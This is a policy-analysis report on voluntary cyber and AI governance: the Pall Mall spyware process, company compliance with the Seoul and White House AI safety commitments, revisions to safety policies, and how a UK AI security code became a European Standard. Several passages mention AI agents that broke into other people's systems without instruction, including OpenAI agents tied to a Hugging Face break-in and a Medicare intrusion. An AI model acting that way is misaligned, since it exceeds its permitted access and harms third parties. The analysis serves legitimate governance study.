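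The Paris Call's most easily traced result is another voluntary process, Britain and France's talks on commercial hacking tools. The two countries present these talks as building on the Call, according to the French Foreign Ministry.

### The Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools

The Pall Mall Process covers companies and individuals that sell ways to break into phones and computers, including spyware, undisclosed software flaws and hacking for hire. Chatham House (2024) found that states often use the tools they buy in ways that violate human rights law or undermine the UN norms.

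Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) lists 26 states, the African Union, the Gulf Cooperation Council and companies such as Google and Microsoft among the participants. Their declaration set out the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Lawfare pointed out that Greece and Poland joined although both faced accusations of abusing spyware for political advantage. It added that the declaration did not commit anyone to do anything.

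A code of practice for states followed in April 2025. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) recommends that governments license exports only to a specific user for a lawful purpose, and have an independent authority review their own use of the tools. Seventeen of its 47 practices begin with the word "exploring", usually followed by "opportunities", so a government could carry out more than a third of the code by considering measures without adopting any.

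Twenty-one governments supported the code at its launch, and 27 had done so by mid-2026. Nine of the 26 states represented in London, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, were not on the list of supporters in late April 2025.

In November 2026 the process produced guidelines under which companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists the 14, of which only 12 had been among the code's first 25 supporters. Greece had supported the code but did not endorse the guidelines. More countries may join later, as happened with the code, but support is still far from a cascade.

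The absences from the Pall Mall Process matter more than the number of participants. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) notes that Israel and India, where important sellers have their headquarters, do not take part, and neither does Spain. It also cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought spyware. The Record reported that most of the companies that attended in 2025 were not the ones whose products had caused concern. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German think tank SWP, defends the small membership. She argues that earlier cyber initiatives gathered many states and achieved little, so the organisers chose a narrow problem and a few like-minded governments, including the United States, which has great influence over the market.

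There is little monitoring of this code either. Britain and France hold quarterly workshops for its supporters and intend to track progress. But in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, Starks (2026) quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, as saying that "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism". Paulus doubts that governments will volunteer for one, because many consider these tools important to their national security.

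Paulus credits the drafting of the code with starting new debates inside governments, a documented change in discussion rather than practice. A Ukrainian study reported by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord found little evidence that any supporter of the code had changed how it handles hacking tools. It also found spyware companies or their infrastructure in seven of the supporting states, including France, Germany and the United States. These findings are weaker evidence against the code than they seem, because the code allows lawful trade in such tools and was about a year old at the time.

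Breaches are also hard to establish because the code lets each state decide what is necessary and legitimate. Italy supported the code in April 2025. In June, an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used spyware from the company Paragon against activists who rescue migrants at sea, but judged the surveillance lawful. A government that considers its surveillance lawful can say it has complied with the code.

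Some critics think the process could do harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, argues that it encourages spyware by treating its use as normal. She disagrees with the organisers, Britain and France, about what the norm should cover. They want governments to use these tools responsibly, while some campaigners want a norm against using them at all. If a norm of responsible use spreads, buying spyware could become more respectable. The counterargument is that around 100 governments have already bought the tools, so few of the states that matter would accept a norm against all use.

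The rules on private military companies may be the most useful precedent for the process. According to RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, the 2025 code was inspired by the Montreux Document, a non-binding text in which governments set out good practice for hiring such companies. A later, separate code binds the companies that join it. The 2026 guidelines have no equivalent to that code, since governments endorsed them and no company had to sign.

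### Whether cyber diplomacy is a model for frontier AI

Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote their report shortly before the 2025 AI summit for the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that works with the Paris Call's supporters. They argue that cyber diplomacy is a better model for governing AI risks than aviation or nuclear power, because AI and cyber technology change at about the same speed. Over two decades, cyber diplomats got governments to accept that international law applies online, gave companies and campaigners some part in the talks, and set up practical cooperation, such as a 68-member group that fights ransomware. Rice and Curtet therefore recommend that governments check whether existing cyber rules already cover an AI risk, and negotiate new rules only for severe risks that existing ones cannot cover.

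Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies helped fund the report, and its recommendation to adapt existing rules would probably suit them. But Rice and Lindsey Curtet are frank about what went wrong, including slow negotiations, overlapping rules and weak enforcement. A larger limitation is that their proposal mainly addresses deliberate misuse of AI and sets malfunctions aside. They do warn that AI agents could attack systems without anyone intending it, but containing agents became the urgent problem a year later.

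The two fields differ most obviously in the number of actors. Almost any state and many criminals can hack or buy the tools to do so, but only a few companies can build a frontier model. A small group should find it easier to agree and to monitor one another. However, a norm cascade depends on many participants, because each state that joins makes it more embarrassing to stay out. Six or seven companies create little of that pressure, and a single refusal may give the others a reason to drop out. The advantage of small numbers also shrinks as other developers catch up.

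The UN norms are a poor fit for frontier AI because of who owns the models. States agreed to the norms, which are mainly about what states do, even though companies own most of the internet's infrastructure. A frontier developer owns its model and decides how to test it, so a norm for states would reach the developer only if its home government acted. The Pall Mall guidelines are a closer fit because in them governments address companies. But the pressure on those companies is supposed to come from governments that buy intrusion tools and license their export. Spyware companies sell largely to governments, while OpenAI and Anthropic have millions of other customers, so losing a government contract would put less pressure on them.

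A power company knows when its grid has gone down, and independent researchers have found much of the evidence on spyware by examining victims' phones. Proving who was responsible is harder. Hugging Face had difficulty doing so after a break-in in July 2026, until OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A developer that skips a safety test or guards its model's weights carelessly may leave no victim and no evidence outside the company. Rice and Lindsey Curtet therefore treat disclosure by developers as a condition for governing misuse at all.

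Disclosure is also where a norm might help soonest. When Prime Minister Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took to report the Medicare intrusion, he had no international norm on notification to cite. If OpenAI and other developers had already accepted a norm of warning victims within, say, three days of discovering an intrusion, he could have said that OpenAI had violated it, and the company would have had to explain why it missed a deadline it had endorsed.

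The analogy with cybersecurity is weaker because AI can make a policy outdated faster than states can agree on norms. The UN took up cybersecurity in the late 1990s and agreed on its eleven norms in 2015. In February 2025, Rice and Lindsey Curtet expected AI to make attacks faster and more frequent without changing their basic nature in the short or medium term, though they warned that progress might prove them wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. The first break-ins by AI agents became public that summer.

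Slow negotiation is less of a problem when a norm describes a harm rather than a technology. The UN norm against damaging power grids applied to the attack on Ukraine's grid, and it applies equally to an attack by an AI agent if a state is behind it. A norm that developers should keep their agents out of other people's systems could last just as long. A norm that named particular models or test scores would need revision every few months, and the UN's consensus procedure has never worked that fast.

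## Whether companies kept the promises made in Seoul

Researchers have watched AI companies more closely than they have watched supporters of the Paris Call, partly because the companies made a promise that can be checked. Those that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a policy on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Anyone can see whether a company has published a policy and what it says. It is harder to find out whether the company follows the policy, and harder still to know whether it would have acted the same way without the commitments.

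### What the companies promised

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the others as G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

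The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The table lists each promise and the discretion it leaves to the company.

| Paragraph | Promise | Discretion left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When to assess during training, and whether to use outside evaluators |
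| II. Thresholds | Define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and monitor how close each model is | Where to set the threshold |
| III. Safeguards | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including "robust security controls" for unreleased weights | What counts as robust |
| IV. Stopping | Continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and otherwise neither develop nor deploy the model | Whether the risk is below the threshold |
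| V. Investment | Keep improving its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI. Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Who holds the roles |
| VII. Transparency | Publish how it carries out paragraphs I to VI | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII. Outside involvement | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and its adherence | Whether to involve anyone |

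A threshold usually describes something a model can do. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science degree to make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A definition at the end of the Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that publishes vague thresholds is therefore at odds with the text, even if it meets the deadline.

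The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, one of which is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. The text therefore covers model protection twice, but neither passage sets a minimum level of security. The only deadline in the text is for publishing a policy.

### Who published a policy, and when

| First policy | Companies |
|---|---|
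| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024, four days before the commitments) |
| After Seoul, in time for Paris | Naver (June 2024), Magic (July 2024), Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon (all February 2025), xAI (a draft, February 2025) |
| After the deadline | Nvidia (by March 2025) |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
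| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The last two rows follow METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a policy on severe risks. That leaves twelve policies from twenty signatories, or ten from the original sixteen. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again in its latest full count, in December 2025.

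Among the first signatories, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu clearly missed the February 2025 deadline. IBM and Samsung also missed it, unless their substitutes for a policy count. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its policy in August. Nvidia was late too, but it had signed only days before the deadline, as had MiniMax and 01.AI.

Some of these companies have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Inflection may have had no such model to write about because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. But Inflection still signed, and the promise to publish has no exemption for companies that fall behind. Mistral has less of an excuse because it kept training large general-purpose models.

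None of the three Chinese signatories published a policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other leading Chinese developers, neither signed the commitments nor published a policy. The Seoul text does not assign anyone to follow up on missed deadlines, so any pressure on a late company has to come from journalists, researchers or other signatories.

### What the policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) records whether each policy includes certain elements. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

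Only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. Cohere met the deadline, but its policy has none of the three and so omits much of what the company promised in paragraphs II and IV.

A policy can include an element in a single vague sentence, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how specific and firm the twelve policies were. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each one, a policy could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

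Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best company's provision on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The thresholds were often too vague to test. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. OpenAI was more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Almost no company described seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept, although under paragraph II trusted actors should have input into the thresholds.

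No company scored above 50% on the promise to stop. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This wording lets xAI decide both whether a risk is unjustifiable and whether to act on it. Seven companies scored 10% or less on stating how often they would test their models. Anthropic got full marks because it set testing intervals in both time and computing power.

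Accountability varied more. OpenAI's policy lets a board committee review management's decisions and the full board reverse them, and G42 committed to yearly external audits. But seven companies did not mention internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive with specific responsibility for these risks. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which would have tested the promise of transparency.

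Scores for protecting model weights ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR still counts xAI among the eleven companies whose policies cover weight security, because a brief statement is enough to pass a test of whether a policy mentions the subject.

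Companies scored lowest in the areas where they had the least experience. Nine scored zero for looking for risks outside the categories they already knew. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This gap mattered more than the others in 2026, when agents broke into other people's systems without being instructed to.

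A low score is not evidence that a company broke its Seoul promises, because Stelling and colleagues compared the policies with an ideal from older industries that is much more demanding than the Seoul text. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. More importantly, they graded documents rather than conduct. A company may have better security than it describes, or it may ignore what it wrote. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a report on the model's capabilities and risks, even though it had committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results.

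The policies were more complete by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all updated theirs. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, still found that the policies had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

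### The study of the White House commitments

The best study of whether companies acted on such promises covers the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, rather than the Seoul ones. Companies made the 2023 commitments to a single government, but they closely resemble the Seoul text. The best practices that companies affirmed in Seoul cover the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, and nine of the first sixteen Seoul signatories had already signed the White House commitments.

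In the peer-reviewed study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator by the end of 2024. They counted only information that the companies had published themselves. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

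The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed in July 2024, about a year after the first group.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of three measures: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three. The researchers give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because only five companies scored above zero, and even if each had two of the three measures, the average would be below 21%.

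These figures measure disclosure as much as security. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and secrecy can be sensible, since a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. Even so, the leading companies published something on the subject, so the others could probably have said more without putting their weights at risk. Without that information, the public had no way to tell which of them guarded their weights well.

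### Compliance without a change in conduct

Suppose ten companies promise to test their models before release, and nine of them already do so. If the tenth starts testing, compliance is 100%, but the promise has changed only one company's behavior.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and his colleagues called the difference between what an agreement requires and what its parties would have done without it the agreement's *depth*. A party can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so high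 compliance with shallow agreements doesn't show whether parties would comply with deep ones.

The White House results include clear examples of shallow promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they already had good commercial reasons to tell customers this. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 companies complied automatically because they made no models that produced either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

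A promise made at Bletchley in 2023 demanded more of companies, because they had to give a government access to unreleased models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to this had yet to provide the access. Downs and his colleagues would expect weaker compliance with a more demanding promise, although one case cannot establish that pattern.

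The companies' publication dates allow a rough test of whether the Seoul commitments had any effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had policies before the summit, and Magic wrote its policy seven months before it signed, so their compliance with the promise to publish is not evidence of an effect. The other eight wrote their first policy after signing, six of them in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline approached. The deadline probably affected when at least some of those six published.

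Companies had other reasons to write such policies. They knew that the EU was preparing legal duties, and customers or employees may have wanted a policy. These pressures could explain why a company eventually wrote one, but the Paris summit explains the rush in early February much better. The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to publish a policy sooner than they would have, and perhaps led a few to publish one that they otherwise would not have published at all.

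The policies that the Seoul summit led companies to write were fairly thin. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, the eight policies that companies first wrote after signing average 16%, compared with 29% for the three that existed before the summit. The companies with the strongest written policies were mostly those that had begun before it. Some of the difference must come from experience, since all three companies with earlier policies had revised them at least once before the researchers graded them.

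There is much less evidence that the Seoul commitments changed how anyone builds or secures a model. Researchers would need to know what a company did before it signed, what it did afterwards and why, and most of those records are inside the companies. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign helps little. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, published no policies. Signing may have led other companies to publish theirs, or the companies that signed may have already intended to.

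### When a company rewrites its own policy

Compliance is hardest to judge when a company revises its approach, because the Seoul text permits revision. Signatories' approaches "may evolve" because the science is still developing, as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Easy revision makes soft law practical, but it also allows a company to remove a promise shortly before it becomes difficult to keep.

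Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would have outside experts test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the August version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the internal councils that review its decisions, and allowed itself to weigh a model's risks against those of competitors' models. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes from either company.

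Anthropic made a more prominent change and explained it at length. Its original policy, from September 2023, was the first of its kind and included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

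Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk. The policy has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

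Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its most important promise because competition had made it hard to keep. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse part of the change but praised its transparency and its commitments to outside audits. A pledge to pause is most valuable when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If the pledge applies only when the company has a comfortable lead, it restrains the company only when pausing is easier.

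Anthropic's argument is still serious, and it exposes a weakness in the Seoul text. Each company promised to stop regardless of what the others did, but had no assurance that the others would stop too. In the earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had already written that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had created the same danger, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Google and Meta also measure some risks against what other models can do. Stelling and colleagues point out that, under such clauses, one company's lower standards can lower everyone else's.

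Whether Anthropic breached the Seoul text depends on how one reads two passages together. In paragraph IV, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. They also promise to set out processes for continuing only when the remaining risk is acceptable. A policy that allows Anthropic to continue because a competitor is close seems to fall short of these commitments. But the passage on revision expressly covers paragraphs I to VIII, including the promise to stop, and Anthropic gave its reasons in public as the passage requires.

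Anthropic probably did not breach the literal text by changing its policy. A critic could reasonably object that the passage on revision refers to "the evolving state of the science", whereas Anthropic's main reason was competition, but nobody has the authority to rule on this. Anthropic would be in clearer breach if it developed a model whose risks it had judged intolerable, though outsiders would depend largely on the company to learn of that judgement. On the same literal reading, xAI and Google DeepMind did worse, because the text requires a company that revises its approach only to explain why, and they weakened particular promises without a clear explanation.

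### What a checkable commitment contains

Most of these disputes come from what the Seoul text leaves out. An outsider can check a commitment if it specifies who must do what by when, what evidence will show that they did it, and who will review that evidence. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that commitments be precise, fit the kind of company, and require public reports, for instance six months after signing.

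The Seoul passage on investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for model weights identifies the actors but gives no date, evidence or reviewer. The act is also too vague, since a company could claim to have complied after spending almost any amount. The following rewrite is an illustration, and no company or forum has adopted it:

> By 30 June 2027, each signatory that trains a frontier model will restrict access to its unreleased weights to a list of named employees, log every access, and run a programme to detect theft by insiders. By 30 September 2027, it will give the logs and the results of a simulated theft to a security auditor that its home government's AI institute has accepted. The auditor will publish whether the company met each requirement, and the company may not delay or edit the findings. The company will also state which of these measures it already had in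 place when it signed.

The simulated theft is included because a company could keep perfect logs and still have poor security. The auditor would see the details but publish only the result for each requirement, which addresses most of the concern that publication would help thieves. The last sentence would help readers judge whether the promise was effective. If every signatory already had all three measures, the auditor could report full compliance, but readers would know that the promise had changed nothing.

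Companies could still revise or abandon such a commitment, and the only penalty for a bad finding would be embarrassment. Probably fewer than twenty companies would sign it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would not count that as a failure in itself, since companies should be less willing to sign a text that requires more of them.

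## How forum discussions become technical security standards

An auditor checking whether a company restricts access to its model weights needs to know what counts as restricting access. Technical standards provide such definitions. They are documents from standards bodies that set out requirements or methods precisely enough for others to check whether they have been followed. By convention, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Standards are voluntary in themselves, so even a "shall" applies only to organisations that choose to follow the standard or must do so under a law or contract.

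Anyone can publish a specification and call it a standard. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE presented a "Weight Custody Manifest", which is meant to lock model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, pointed out that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The design may still be good. A standards body adds a procedure in which competitors, governments and other experts can object before publication.

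### Who may propose a standard and who votes

| Body | Who may propose or contribute | Who approves | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Mainly national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI | National bodies, one vote each; two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | About three years |
| ITU, technical texts | Member states, companies and universities that belong to ITU | The members, if nobody objects in a last call of about four weeks | Weeks for approval, after drafting |
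| ITU, texts with policy or regulatory effects | The same | Member states only | Several months for approval, after drafting |
| ETSI specification | Any four members, including companies | The technical committee, by consensus or a weighted vote | Months |
| ETSI European Standard | The same | National standards bodies, by weighted vote | Several months more |

A discussion forum such as the Internet Governance Forum has no vote on wording, no procedure for settling objections, and no committee to correct the text later. *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration* (Alania, 2023) describes a workshop on AI standards at the forum's 2023 meeting in Kyoto. Speakers from Britain, Canada, Singapore and Australia discussed who takes part in standards work and why many groups can't. Officials may have learned from the workshop, but they had no draft to adopt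 and no means of adopting one.

A forum has a clearer route to a decision when the organisation that runs it also runs the decision-making meeting. According to IT-Online, ITU held a policy forum in Nassau in 2026 that adopted five non-binding "Opinions", two months before its highest decision-making meeting. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 states agreed at that meeting, in Doha in November, to support the development of international AI standards. Many of the same governments presumably took part in both meetings, so the Opinions could have saved time in Doha. The Doha agreement was still an instruction to work on standards, which ITU's technical study groups have to develop.

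### From proposal to published text

At ISO and IEC, a project begins with a ballot of about twelve weeks, in which the committee's member countries decide whether the subject deserves a standard and whether enough of them will send experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until its members settle the main disagreements. National bodies next have twelve weeks to vote on a full draft. If they approve it but want technical changes, they have eight weeks to vote on a final version. On the usual three-year schedule, a committee that began work when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have published its standard in the spring of 2026, about when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview.

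ITU can approve a text much faster. On 24 January 2025, a study group consented to a standard on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. ITU approved it 51 days later, on 16 March, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). That period excludes drafting, so it can't be compared directly with ISO's three years. The procedure is also fastest when nobody objects, which is more likely when a text requires little.

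### The UK code that became a European Standard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The government used the guidelines to draft a code of practice and planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard.

| Date | Text | Who approved it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
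| May 2024 | Draft code | UK government, for consultation | 12 principles |
| 31 January 2025 | Voluntary code of practice | UK government | 13 principles, 72 provisions |
| April 2025 | Specification TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | 13 principles, 72 provisions |
| December 2025 | European Standard EN 304 223 | National standards bodies | 13 principles, 72 provisions |

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Four-fifths of those who answered the question supported the plan for a code followed by a standard. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. Only 45% of respondents thought the level of detail was sufficient, while 32% did not.

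Officials made three main changes. They added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of models and data securely. They replaced "data controllers", which already had a meaning in privacy law, with "data custodians". They also added a category for people and systems that AI affects indirectly. They refused to add more detail to the provisions because they did not want the code to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide instead.

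ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains the same 72 provisions, in the same order, as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), with few changes. ETSI removed a reference to "UK consumers", explained how the code's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act, and tidied some sentences. In both texts, the same 49 provisions are requirements containing a "shall", and the other 23 are only recommendations.

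The status of the text changed much more than its content. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. Those bodies could comment and vote from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. One government's draft advice was therefore due to become a national standard across much of Europe within two and a half years of that government opening its consultation. The British officials who wrote the first draft had far more influence over the wording than anyone who voted on it later.

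### What the forums contributed to the standard

The AI summits seem to have contributed little. A complete draft went out for consultation six days before the Seoul summit, so that summit cannot have inspired it. The Bletchley summit came earlier, but the minister's foreword to the consultation response connects both summits instead to a planned law for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

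The standard's references include company documents, such as OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, and texts by government agencies, but no summit declaration and nothing from the Internet Governance Forum. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, a scientific foundation for standards development. That may prove true of later standards, but this one doesn't cite the report either.

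The G7 provides one weak connection. Five of the 13 principles refer readers to the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, and Japan sought views on that code at the Kyoto forum. A remark made in Kyoto could in theory have reached ETSI through the code, though nobody has shown that one did.

Britain had taken the same path before the first AI summit. In October 2018 it published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, also with 13 points. ETSI turned that code into a specification in February 2019 and a European Standard in June 2020. The AI standard would therefore probably have appeared without the summits. However, in the NCSC presentation *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, British officials said their research included collaboration "in multilateral fora". Such meetings may have helped them find supporters.

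### ITU's benchmark and its new commission

ITU's benchmarking standard, F.748.44, sets out how to test a foundation model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The standard's table of contents has no heading for security or dangerous capabilities. A company could follow the standard to show that its model reasons well without checking whether the model can break into a hospital's network. A broader framework that ITU approved in December 2025 (described in CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*) lists security as one of several criteria for judging a model.

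A focus group that ITU launched in July 2026 on verifying the identity of AI agents is more relevant to agents. Stokel-Walker reports that its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and South Korean governments. If websites could reliably tell whose agent was visiting, OpenAI's agents could not have used other people's sites for long without someone tracing them. But a focus group only prepares material, which a study group then has to turn into a standard. Even with a standard, an agent that breaks into a site may not present any credentials.

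That same month ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members. Twenty-seven come from individual companies, nine represent governments or the African Union, and five lead international agencies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have seats, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI do not. The members closest to civil society are a priest who runs a foundation on technology and a former IKEA executive who chairs a business-led non-profit.

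The Commission has no part in approving standards. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes the Commission's purpose as finding practical ways to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation. In KT Press's account, members mainly discussed access to AI when they met online in October. Because so many of its members are chief executives, the Commission could persuade companies to adopt an existing standard, but nothing suggests it has tried.

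At the Geneva summit, ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that genuinely binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. This is a paraphrase from Stokel-Walker's report in Tech Policy Press on 10 July 2026, which directly quotes only his description of what remains possible, "national frameworks applied globally". His remark was about present politics and should not be cited as a claim that a treaty could never work. ITU staff have a stake in the matter because the agency produces voluntary standards, but his assessment is plausible given how few states have ratified even the Council of Europe's loosely worded convention.

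### How a voluntary standard gains force

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. If a health ministry's contract requires its AI supplier to meet EN 304 223, the ministry can sue for breach if the supplier does not. Insurers can also refuse cover or charge more when a company has no certificate. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want independent evidence, though some of its figures come from BSI, which sells the assessments. Pressure from customers also depends on their having an alternative, and a company that wants the most capable model has only a few suppliers to choose from.

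Laws have a stronger effect. Under EU product law, a manufacturer that follows a standard the European Commission has cited for that purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may comply in another way but then has to prove it, so most follow the standard. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI put 17 standards up for approval in August 2026 to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission does not seem to have cited the AI standard in this way yet. ETSI says the standard could support the AI Act's security provisions, but its entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

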